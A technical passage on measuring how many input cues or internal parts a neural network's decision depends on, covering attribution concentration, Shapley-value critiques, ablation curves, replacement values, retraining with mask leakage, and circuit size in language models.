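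Different measures of concentration also rank attribution methods differently. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, applied six attribution methods to six image classifiers and measured the concentration of the resulting maps in five ways. For a ResNet101, guided integrated gradients gave the least concentrated maps by entropy but the second most concentrated by the Gini index. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, ranked third by entropy and last by Gini.

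Some of this disagreement may come from how Myana and colleagues prepared the maps. They calculated entropy from a greyscale version and the Gini index from a separate visualization. If a map contains both positive and negative scores, a score of zero can become mid-grey, which would make an almost empty map look evenly filled.

Across the six methods, the entropy for the ResNet101 ranged from 0.875 to 0.998 of its maximum. For a map of 224 by 224 pixels, this is a large difference, from an effective number of about 13,000 pixels to about 49,000.

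Attribution scores can also become more or less concentrated while the relevant cues stay the same. Irregular gradients give small scores to pixels that contain little or no evidence, so a method that suppresses this noise produces a more concentrated map of the same decision. Myana and colleagues propose a method with an adjustable temperature that controls concentration directly. A low temperature concentrates the scores on a few pixels, and a high one spreads them almost evenly. An analyst could therefore get very different counts from the same network by changing the temperature.

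A concentrated map may not highlight the right pixels. Entropy and the Gini index depend only on the list of scores, so shuffling the scores among the pixels leaves both unchanged. IDGI, a method that weights each pixel by its squared gradient, had the highest Gini index on five of the six networks, but its maps overlapped least with the objects' outlines on all six. A network may legitimately use the background, so poor overlap does not prove the scores are wrong, but Myana and colleagues attribute the isolated peaks in IDGI's maps to irregular gradients.

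### The dispute over Shapley values

Shapley values can also conflict with proved explanations. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a cue irrelevant to a decision if it belongs to no minimal proved subset. Such a cue also belongs to no minimal necessary set, by the duality described earlier. They prove that, for any number of cues from four up, there is a policy and an input for which an irrelevant cue has the largest Shapley value.

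Their smallest example has four on/off cues. The policy returns 1 if cue 4 is on and exactly two of cues 1, 2 and 3 are on. When all four cues are on, it returns 0 because cues 1, 2 and 3 are all on. Keeping those three on guarantees a 0 whether cue 4 is on or off. If any of them could vary, the output could become 1, so they form the only minimal proved subset, and cue 4 is irrelevant to this decision.

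For the Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva let each absent cue be on or off with equal probability. If none of the first three cues is fixed, exactly two of them are on with a probability of 3/8. Cue 4 is on half the time, so the average output is 3/16. Fixing cue 4 on doubles it to 3/8, a gain of 3/16. With one or two of the other cues already fixed, the gain is 1/4, and with all three fixed it is 0. The Shapley value gives these four cases equal weight:

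φ₄ = (3/16 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0) / 4 = 11/64 ≈ 0.17

Cues 1, 2 and 3 each score about −0.12, so cue 4 has the largest absolute score. The effective number of cues is 3.9, although the only minimal proved subset contains three cues.

The construction for larger inputs works in the same way. The policy returns 1 if the last cue is on and exactly one of the others is off. When every cue is on, fixing all the others guarantees an output of 0, so the last cue is irrelevant. But fixing the last cue still raises the average output while some of the others are unknown.

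The opposite error, a score of zero for a relevant cue, also occurs. Suppose a policy copies cue 1 when cue 3 is off and cue 2 when cue 3 is on. With all three on, cues 2 and 3 form a minimal proved subset, as do cues 1 and 2. Cue 3 is therefore relevant, but its Shapley value is zero. Fixing it lowers the average output by 1/4 if only cue 1 is known and raises it by 1/4 if only cue 2 is known, and the two effects cancel.

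These proofs show that such policies exist at every size, but not that they are common. The proven minimum number of policies that give an irrelevant cue a nonzero score is roughly the square root of the total number of policies, or about 250 out of 65,536 for four cues. Huang and Marques-Silva call their bounds loose, so the true number may be much higher.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) reports such cases in less artificial models. In a decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, at least one irrelevant cue outscored a relevant one for 151 of 768 possible inputs, or about 20%. The rate was 17% for a decision tree that judges whether fruit is ripe, and between 11.5% and 33.3% for five other small models. All seven models have six to nine cues, and the calculations treat every combination of values as equally likely, so the rates may not carry over to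 large networks and real data.

In one case from the meningitis tree, the patient was over five, lived in a rural area and was not vomiting. Age together with either of the other two facts was enough to guarantee the prediction. The absence of petechiae, small spots caused by bleeding under the skin, was irrelevant, yet its Shapley value was −0.14, compared with about 0.04 each for living in a rural area and not vomiting.

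For another patient with the same prediction, the presence of petechiae was enough on its own. Their absence in the first patient removes that route to the prediction and makes it less likely on average, so the score is negative. But once the first patient's age and home are known, the prediction is certain with or without petechiae. The Shapley value measures how much a cue shifts the average output as other cues become known, whereas a cue is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of cues that guarantees the decision.

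Huang and Marques-Silva discuss several objections to their earlier work, including this reply. They reject the idea that the two measures describe different kinds of importance, because earlier authors had promised that a cue with no influence would score zero. They also construct classifiers in which one cue alone determines whether the answer is class 1. That cue scores zero, while cues that have no effect on whether the answer is class 1 get nonzero scores.

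That last example is less damaging than it looks, because it relies on averaging the class labels 0, 1, 2, 5 and 8 as if they were quantities. If the value function is instead the probability of class 1, the decisive cue gets all the credit. The four-cue example doesn't have this problem, since its only outputs are 0 and 1.

Using a different baseline does not necessarily solve the problem. Huang and Marques-Silva report that they found even more conflicts in initial experiments with fixed baselines. In the four-cue example, an all-off baseline widens the gap, giving cue 4 a score of 0.25 and each of the others about −0.08.

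Later work keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes new value functions and a simple modification of the SHAP program. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the conflicts entirely to the usual value function and replaces it with a test of whether the fixed cues are sufficient for the decision. If v(S) is 1 when fixing the cues in S guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise, cues 1, 2 and 3 in the four-cue example score 1/3 each and cue 4 scores 0, so the effective number is 3.

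*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) formally requires that a cue score zero if and only if it is irrelevant. It also requires the value function to work for non-numeric classes, which rules out averaging labels.

The repaired scores are harder to compute because each value of v requires a proof instead of an average. Like proved explanations, they are also sensitive to unrealistic completions. A single unrealistic completion can be enough for a cue to receive credit, while a cue that strongly shifts the average output can receive none. For the example policies, the effective numbers are still 1, 9, 9 and 9 after the repair.

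### Interaction scores

Very different rules can produce the same even split of credit. For example, three policies might each take two on/off cues, both of which are on. The first returns half the number of cues that are on, the second returns 1 only if both are on, and the third returns 1 if either is on. With an all-off baseline, each cue has a Shapley value of 0.5 in all three policies, so the scores don't show whether a policy adds the cues' effects, requires both cues or requires only one.

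An interaction score compares the effect of two cues together with the sum of their separate effects:

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

Here S is the set of other cues present. With no others present, the score is 0 for the policy that adds its cues, 1 for the policy that needs both, and −1 for the policy that needs either. A positive score means the cues have more effect together than separately, and a negative score means their effects overlap.

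When there are more than two cues, a pair's interaction score can depend on which other cues are present. The Shapley interaction index averages the score over all sets of other cues, giving equal weight to each possible set size, from zero to seven when there are nine cues. The table gives this average for any pair of cues in each example policy, along with the average absolute value of the score. The policy in the last row returns the fraction of its nine cues that are on.

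| Policy | Effective number | Average interaction | Average size, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONE-CUE | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TALLY | 9 | 0 | 0.25 |
| ANY-CUE | 9 | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| PARITY | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Fraction on | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary average identifies only ANY-CUE, whose cues can replace each other. In TALLY, when three other cues are on, both cues in a pair must be on to reach the threshold of five, so their interaction score is 1. When four others are on, either cue is enough, so the score is −1. These scores cancel. In PARITY, the interaction alternates between −2 and 2 and also averages zero.

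Ignoring the sign separates the four policies that share an effective number of 9, but the analyst has to keep the result for each set of other cues instead of only the final average. Even the simplest version takes a lot of computation for images. A 224 by 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, so analysts have to group the pixels into regions or test only some of the pairs.

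## Ablation curves, replacement values and retraining

Attribution scores rank the cues but don't show how removing the top-ranked ones affects the decision. An analyst can test this by removing the cues one at a time, highest score first, and running the network after each removal. Plotting the output against the number of cues removed gives an ablation curve. The number of cues removed when the decision changes is another measure of how many cues the decision depends on.

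### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve starts from the full input and masks the highest-scoring cue first. An insertion curve starts from the baseline, with every cue masked, and restores the highest-scoring cue first. With a good ranking, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early.

Reading a count off a deletion curve requires a stopping point, such as the step where the decision flips or where the output falls to half its original value. These can be far apart. A network that chooses between 1,000 classes may keep its top answer while its confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.2, because every other class is still well below 0.2. The step size also matters. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) plots the probability that a language model's decision has flipped, and removes 5% of the text at each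 step. In a text of 400 words, each step would remove 20 words, so the curve could not distinguish a decision that depends on one word from one that depends on twenty.

The table describes both curves for the example policies on an input with all nine cues on, where masking sets a cue to zero. The area under each curve is the average output over the nine steps. ONE-CUE appears twice because its curves depend on where the ranking places cue 1. The other policies treat all nine cues alike, so each one's curves are the same under every ranking.

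| Policy | Deletion: first step with output 0 | Insertion: first step with output 1 | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONE-CUE, cue 1 ranked first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ONE-CUE, cue 1 ranked fifth | 5 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| TALLY | 5 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| ANY-CUE | 9 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |
| PARITY | 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

With the best ranking, the deletion step is the size of the smallest set of cues that changes the decision when masked. The insertion step is the size of the smallest set that keeps the decision when all other cues are masked. ANY-CUE's decision changes only after nine cues are removed but returns once one is restored, which shows that its evidence is redundant. An analyst who plots only the insertion curve cannot tell ANY-CUE from ONE-CUE.

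PARITY's curves alternate between 0 and 1 at every step, so the first change is a poor guide to the rest of the curve. Some studies remove these reversals. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) rescales each curve to run between 0 and 1, then replaces each point on a deletion curve with the lowest value so far and each point on an insertion curve with the highest so far. This would give PARITY the same curves as ONE-CUE with cue 1 ranked first.

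### What the area under the curve measures

Researchers mostly use the area to compare attribution methods on the same network. It is seriously flawed as a measure of how many cues a network uses, because a large deletion area can mean either that the decision depends on many cues or that the ranking failed to put the important ones first. For example, ONE-CUE with a mediocre ranking has exactly the same two curves as TALLY, although ONE-CUE uses a single cue and TALLY uses nine.

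PARITY also has the same areas as TALLY, although their curves look nothing alike, so the curves are more informative than the areas.

One partial check is to compare the ranking with a random order, which Sarpong and Commey describe as the usual reference line. For ONE-CUE, random orders give an average deletion area of 0.44, compared with 0 for the best ranking. The other three policies have no gap, because no ranking can beat a random one when all cues count equally. A wide gap is therefore evidence that some cues matter much more than others, but a narrow gap is harder to interpret because a poor ranking also produces one.

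Areas are also hard to compare between networks, because a network that is more confident throughout will have a larger area than another that changes its answer at the same step. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, therefore rescale each network's average curve using its lowest and highest values before computing the area. This removes the difference in confidence, but the area still depends on the quality of the ranking.

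### Optimizing the ranking directly

A count inflated by a poor ranking should fall when the ranking improves. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a second network, Ra-NEM, to produce rankings with the best possible curves. For each training image, they drew a random number k, kept the k highest-scoring pixels, and replaced the rest with zeros, a blurred copy or random noise. They then adjusted Ra-NEM, but not the classifier, to raise the classifier's confidence in its original answer. The insertion area is this confidence averaged over all values of k.

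The table gives the average percentage of the image that had to be set to zero before the classifier changed its answer. RISE is an older method that scores pixels by masking random parts of the image.

| Source of the ranking | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 31.3 | 53.2 |
| RISE | 24.2 | 43.8 |
| Ra-NEM | 16.8 | 21.2 |

Within each column, the network and the replacement value are the same, so the differences come entirely from the ranking. Ranking pixels by integrated gradients instead of Ra-NEM nearly doubles the number that ResNet50 seems to need, and multiplies the number for ConvNeXt by two and a half. As a result, ConvNeXt seems to need 70% more pixels than ResNet50 under integrated gradients, but only 26% more under Ra-NEM.

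Even the lowest figures are upper limits, because better rankings than Ra-NEM's exist for some networks. On a fourth classifier, VGG16, Ra-NEM's combined score for the two curves was only the fifth best.

A single ranking may also fail to give the best set of every size. Møller and colleagues prove that the ranking with the largest insertion area does so if each best set contains the next smaller one, but they concede that this condition is arguably unrealistic for many models. The condition fails in the earlier example, where cue A gives a confidence of 0.90 and cues B, C and D together give 0.95, because A is the best single cue but is not in the best set of three.

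Møller and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to optimize the curves directly, but there were at least two. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network on both curves. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimizes the insertion curve to see what happens inside the classifier as its score improves. It reports that completely black images can also produce high confidence. A steep insertion curve is therefore no better than a small sufficient subset as evidence of what the classifier relied on in the original photograph.

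### How the replacement value changes the count

Every point on an ablation curve except the intact input depends on what replaces the missing cues. Suppose we set each masked cue in the example policies by a fair coin toss, instead of setting it to zero, and plot the probability that the output is 1. TALLY's deletion curve now takes nine steps to fall to one half. ANY-CUE's never falls that far, because nine coin tosses almost always turn on at least one cue. PARITY's falls to one half at the first step and stays there, exactly like ONE-CUE's with cue 1 ranked first.

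Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured the effect on a real network, a ResNet-18 that classified 84.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They ranked the pixels with a version of integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image. They then removed the same pixels in the same order each time and changed only what replaced them. The table gives the network's accuracy in per cent.

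| Pixels removed | Average colour | Estimate from neighbouring pixels | Pixels from a generative network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.1 | 67.7 | 74.5 |
| 30% | 22.0 | 54.1 | 69.1 |
| 50% | 14.7 | 45.6 | 66.6 |
| 70% | 11.5 | 36.9 | 60.7 |
| 90% | 10.9 | 24.6 | 25.5 |

If we measure the count as the share of pixels removed by the time accuracy has halved, interpolating between these rows gives about 12%, 58% and 80%. The same network with the same ranking can therefore seem to depend on a small part of the image or on most of it.

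None of the three figures is the true one. Filling in the average colour leaves specks that don't occur in photographs, and these may disrupt the network more than the missing information does. The other two replacements put some of the information back. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so most of a pixel's value can be predicted from its neighbours. The generative network sometimes added patterns to an animal that were not in the original image.

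### Inputs unlike the training data

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike the data the network trained on. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out parts of a photograph shifted predictions towards unrelated classes and kept the network from properly using the parts still visible. Explanations from LIME, which relies on such masking, became indistinguishable from random ones.

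Researchers have given different reasons why it is a problem that masked inputs are unfamiliar to the network. Sara Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that accuracy on masked inputs may drop because information is missing or because the input is unfamiliar, and that the test cannot separate the two causes. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that for one trained network the cause is clear, because the analyst replaced some cues and the output changed. They think the problem is that people expect the result to reflect what the network learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs it may instead reflect accidents of training.

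Their example is a language model trained to rate single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the analyst replaces it with a mask token and compares the model's ratings of the two. The mask token never occurred in the training data, so its rating depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. Every importance score for this model includes that arbitrary rating.

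This argument also applies to counts. Two networks could treat real inputs identically and still have different ablation curves because their starting weights led to different responses to grey squares.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (*Back to the Baseline*, 2025) compared 11 replacement schemes on a ResNet50, including noise, fixed values, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion curve's ranking of attribution methods changed greatly from one scheme to another. They show that this can happen even in a linear model, which multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose cue A has the value 10 and a weight of 1, and cue B has the value 1 and a weight of 3. Setting A to zero changes the output by 10 and setting B to zero changes it by 3, so A matters more. If the analyst instead adds the same amount of noise to each cue, B changes the output three times as much as A.

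The rankings from insertion curves were more stable, but this is worrying because the stability comes from how the curves start. An insertion curve starts from an image that contains only replacement values, which is unfamiliar to the network, so it tends to favour whichever ranking makes the image more familiar fastest. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image lay from familiar ones in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the usual range, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from more ordinary ones.

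An early rise in the insertion curve is therefore weak evidence that a policy uses few cues, because it occurs when the image is almost blank. An early fall in the deletion curve is somewhat better evidence, because most of the image is still intact. But it can still mislead, since replacing only a tenth of the pixels with the average colour caused the drop from 84.5 to 44.1%.

A few clearly different methods can still keep the same order when the replacement value changes, even if their scores change. Møller and colleagues tried noise, zeros and blur as replacements on ConvNeXt. Ra-NEM's score (its insertion area minus its deletion area) ranged from 0.26 to 0.47, but it beat RISE and integrated gradients each time.

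### Attempts to find a better replacement

A good replacement should remove the information in a cue and still leave an input that the network can process normally. Picard and colleagues found that existing schemes trade one of these properties off against the other. With most schemes, the network also confidently named a class even when the image consisted entirely of replacement values. They improved the trade-off with an artificial image, optimized separately for each network, that produces zero activity in the second-to-last layer. But because each network gets its own replacement image, differences between two networks' counts may partly reflect differences between the images.

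Transformers let the analyst remove part of an image more directly, by leaving out some of its patches. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that this greatly reduced the bias. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, uses a related technique called attention masking, which stops the network from drawing information from the removed patches. The study compared attention masking with other replacements and found that the choice changed the shape of the curves and which of the two best attribution methods ranked first. It chose attention masking as the most principled option.

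Another approach is to train the model on masked inputs, so that they resemble its training data. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text that kept a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its words and had the same label as the original. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) do something similar for images in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*. They train a classifier on whole images and on masked ones, in which noise with the same mean and spread as the image covers the hidden regions.

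Training on masked inputs may itself teach a model to decide from a few cues, a drawback shared with networks trained to supply their own short subsets. Such training cannot show how many cues the decisions of a model already in use depend on.

### Retraining on what is left

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more radical solution called remove and retrain, or ROAR. The analyst ranks the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share in each, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. The new network has seen the replacement values during training, so any loss of accuracy on the altered test images should come from missing information.

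When Rong and colleagues replaced half the pixels with the average colour, the accuracy of the network they tested fell to 14.7%, but new networks trained on such images reached 75.0%. Most of the drop was therefore due to the unfamiliar input rather than to a lack of usable information.

Retraining, by contrast, measures how well any network could predict the label from the remaining cues, regardless of which cues the original network used. Suppose all 512 inputs to the example policies are equally likely, and the analyst removes cue 1 from each. A new network could still predict TALLY's output 86% of the time from the other eight cues. It could predict the output of ONE-CUE or PARITY no more than 50% of the time, even though ONE-CUE uses a single cue and PARITY uses all nine.

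Carter and colleagues used retraining to test whether the tiny pixel subsets in their overinterpretation study contained real information. They kept 5% of each CIFAR-10 image, or about 51 pixels, chosen by backward selection, and set the rest to zero. They then trained new networks on these images and evaluated them on test images reduced in the same way. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

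| Network | Full images | Chosen 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4%, compared with 77.5% for the standard version on whole images.

The random pixels are informative, since networks trained on them reached about 50% accuracy. Networks trained on full images did no better than guessing on the same pixels. A network's failure on masked images can therefore be weak evidence about how much information those images contain.

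Carter and colleagues conclude that the chosen pixels are valid statistical signals in the dataset. That would support the idea that a network can classify photographs well from about fifty pixels. Alternatively, the choice of pixels may itself convey the label.

### How the choice of pixels can carry the label

Rong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution method gives the object's pixels the highest scores, so the analyst removes them, which leaves a blank area where the object was. A new network trained on the altered pictures can get every answer right from the position of the blank area, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the removed pixels did not matter.

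They express this as an equation:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here C is the class, x′ is the altered image, M is the mask (the record of which pixels the analyst removed), and I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The left side determines how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right, which the analyst wants to measure, is the information that the altered image adds once the mask is known. The second is the information in the mask itself. The third is the information that the mask adds once the altered image is known. If the replacement value is easy to recognize, the altered image reveals the mask completely, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

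Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone to see how large this effect could be. Across masks from eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, its highest accuracy was almost 80%, compared with about 85% for a network trained on full images. A small network could also identify the pixels with the fixed replacement value almost without error. In such tests, a retrained network could get most of its accuracy from the positions of the missing pixels.

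The subsets that Carter and colleagues used could easily carry such a code, since there are about 2²⁸⁸ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and ten recognizable patterns would be enough to identify the ten classes. Backward selection is designed to retain pixels that keep the original network confident in its answer, so the pattern of selected pixels may well depend on that answer.

As a precaution, Carter and colleagues chose the pixels to support the original network's prediction, whether or not it was correct, so the choice could not reveal the true label of a misclassified image. It could still reveal the prediction, which was correct for 92 to 95% of the test images. The comparison with random subsets shows that the number of pixels alone does not explain the high accuracy. It cannot show whether the chosen positions matter, because the random positions are unrelated to the class.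 The study did not include a direct test of this, which would have been to train a network on the masks alone.

Some of its other results are what a leak would produce. ResNet20 networks trained on pixels chosen by a ResNet18 reached 94.9% accuracy, higher than ResNet20 reaches on full images. ResNet18 networks trained on pixels chosen by a ResNet20 reached only 92.5%, below their usual 95.2%. Accuracy was higher when the more accurate network had chosen the pixels, as it would be if the choice revealed that network's answer. Carter and colleagues interpret the same results as evidence that the pixels contain signals any architecture can use.

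The new networks also did badly on whole images. ResNet20 networks trained on chosen pixels classified 21% of the images correctly, compared with 39% for those trained on random pixels. This is weaker evidence, because neither group was trained on whole images and because, with VGG16, the networks trained on chosen pixels did better.

Rong and colleagues' 80% does not show how much information leaked in the earlier study, because their masks came from different attribution methods. A mask that traces the outline of a ship contains real information about the image, even if none of it is in the values of the remaining pixels. The retraining result shows that the chosen pixels and their positions together are enough to predict the label. It does not show how much the pixel values contribute, so it cannot establish that fifty pixel values are enough to classify a photograph.

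### Hiding the mask

To stop the leak, Rong and colleagues made the replaced pixels harder to spot. Their method, remove and debias (ROAD), estimates each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting those directly beside, above or below it by 1/6 and the diagonal ones by 1/12. If some neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to recognize the averages.

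When half the pixels were replaced with estimates from their neighbours, retrained networks reached 67.5% accuracy, compared with 75.0% when the pixels were replaced with the average colour. The difference is consistent with the average colour leaking information through the mask, especially since the neighbour estimates restore some of the missing information and should, if anything, raise accuracy.

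The neighbour estimates also made other results more consistent. An attribution method should do well whether the analyst removes the most or the least important pixels first. The correlation between the two tests' rankings of the eight methods rose from −0.01 with the average colour to 0.61 with the neighbour estimates. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Rong and colleagues therefore skip the retraining, which cuts computing time by about 99%. However, the accuracies still differed widely, at 67.5% with retraining and 45.6% without, so the two versions would give very different counts.

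Leaks can occur without outlines or any other visual shape. In *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) built small logical tasks from AND, OR and XOR operations on independent inputs, so they could calculate exactly what the inputs left after masking revealed. When they masked the low-scoring inputs and retrained, the new networks were more accurate than logic alone allowed. Good guesses based on the odds could explain the excess when the final operation was AND or OR, but not when it was XOR. Some retrained networks gave different answers to examples whose remaining relevant values were identical, so the difference had to come from something else, such as the pattern of masking.

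The risk is greater when one network learns to choose the cues while another learns to predict from them, because the choice of cues can come to encode the answer. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, give the example of a café that sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25 °C. If the first network replaces the temperature with zero on every warm day, the second can learn that zero means "warm". Its predictions remain perfect, but the explanation omits the temperature on all those days, although it is the only cue that matters. The networks described earlier that supply their own short subsets also learn to select and predict together, so some of their subsets may be small for the same reason.

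Ellinson and colleagues tested cue-selection methods on simulated data in which one cue determined which of the others mattered. In theory, a pair of networks could hide that cue half the time without losing accuracy. Two existing methods that replace unselected cues with zeros identified it in about 51% and 58% of cases. *Hide&Seek* replaces each unselected cue with a random value drawn from the data, and typically identified it every time.

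These random values fit each cue separately but may not fit the cues that remain, so a network could still learn to recognize unlikely combinations. Ellinson and colleagues found no sign of this, even with strongly correlated cues. But selecting the right cues was still difficult when one cue determined which others mattered. In three such tasks, which used credit-card records with artificial labels, 28 to 41% of the cues selected by *Hide&Seek* and two rival methods were irrelevant.

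## Circuit size: how many internal parts produce an output

Analysts can ablate a network's internal parts as well as its input. They switch off some of the parts and measure how the output changes. A circuit is a subset of these parts that reproduces a chosen behaviour when the analyst ablates the rest, and its size is the number of parts it contains.

Published counts for language models range from one part to more than 200,000. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers count as a part and in how they add up parts that push the output in opposite directions.

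### Neurons, attention channels and learned features

A language model predicts the next token of a text. Most language models are transformers. At each position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as a code for the token at that position. Every layer reads the stream and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary and predicts the token with the highest logit.

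Neurons are in the feed-forward block of each layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes the sum through a fixed curve to get its activation. It then multiplies a fixed pattern by that activation and adds the result to the stream.

Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. A head consists of several channels. Like a neuron, each channel adds a fixed pattern multiplied by a single number, so analysts can count channels and neurons together.

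Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers count learned features instead of neurons. They train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity at one point in the model as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. A transcoder similarly uses a few features to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. Neither reproduces the original activity perfectly.

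The choice of unit changes the scale of any count. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) divides the model Gemma-2-2B into 234 components (attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks), 239,616 neurons, or 425,984 learned features.

### Scoring, ablating and testing

The usual search for a circuit has four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and a number m that measures it, such as the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one.
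2. Score every part by its estimated effect on m.
3. Keep the k parts with the highest scores, ablate all the others and measure m again.
4. Repeat with different values of k to see how many parts the behaviour needs.

Ablating a part means replacing its activation, usually with zero or with its average over a dataset. Running the model once per part would be slow, so researchers estimate the scores from gradients. Some use integrated gradients. A faster method, relevance patching (RelP), freezes the nonlinear steps at their values for the actual input, so that scoring can treat the network as linear and needs only one backward pass.

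Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, judge a circuit C by two standard measures:

Faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness(C) = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m(M) is the average result for the intact model, m(C) is the result with only the circuit working, m(M∖C) with everything except the circuit working, and m(∅) with every part ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Lower completeness is better, despite the name, and the term is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.

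Suppose m is 5 for the intact model and 1 with every part ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 1.4, its completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.1.

The second measure, completeness, detects redundancy. If a model contains two copies of the same mechanism and either is enough to produce the output, a circuit with only one copy has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, because the other copy keeps working when the analyst removes the first. Only a circuit containing both copies gets a perfect result on both measures. Requiring both therefore raises the count of parts when there are substitutes, as it did for the complete sets of cues in ANY-CUE.

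### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", which should be followed by "are" and "is". For each of four sentence types, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs and tested the circuit on 40 others.

Earlier studies had found that circuits of neurons were much larger than circuits of learned features. Oskin notes in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) that in one study, by Marks and colleagues, a circuit needed about 100 features but about 1,500 neurons. Arora and colleagues closed the gap with two changes.

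First, Arora and colleagues treated the activations of individual neurons as the parts, instead of the usual choice, the individual numbers in a feed-forward block's output. This made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. Each neuron's pattern spreads across the numbers in the output, so preserving one neuron's effect can mean keeping many of those numbers. Arora and colleagues also point out that the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes a network more likely to store a meaningful quantity in a single neuron, while nothing similar favours the individual numbers in the output.

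The second change was to score the neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the circuits were as small as those made of features.

This count covers only neurons, so the attention heads worked normally. It also counts the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two parts. A lower standard gives a smaller circuit. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) looks only at the position of the subject and requires only half of the effect. In Pythia-1B, this took 42 neurons after 8,000 training steps, 21 after 18,000 and 41 after 50,000. The study concludes that these circuits shrink during training, although the three figures don't fall steadily.

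Arora and colleagues also traced how a version of the Llama model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the total for the top five tokens, which left 257 neurons. They then picked out 23 with informative descriptions by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's answer for five of the six groups. Across 50 such questions, changing one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched most answers from the capital to the state.

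### Are circuits of learned features smaller?

Li and Subramani found that, in Gemma-2-2B, circuits of learned features were about a tenth the size of circuits of neurons. Across six tasks, the feature circuits averaged 226 features and the neuron circuits 2,242 neurons, and removing either kind of circuit did similar damage to the model's accuracy. This seems to contradict Arora and colleagues, but the two studies chose circuit size in different ways.

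Arora and colleagues varied the circuit's size to look for the point where it reproduced the behaviour. Li and Subramani selected the top-scoring 10% of parts for each of 1,000 examples, then formed the task's circuit from the parts selected in at least half of the examples.

For neurons, the 10% was taken from all 239,616, or about 24,000 per example. Features received a score only if they responded differently to the original input and an altered copy, which left 10,700 to 31,100 per example, so the top 10% was about 1,100 to 3,100. The neuron selection was therefore 8 to 22 times larger before anyone tested what the parts did, which could explain most of the tenfold gap. The similar damage from removing 2,242 neurons does not show that all of them mattered.

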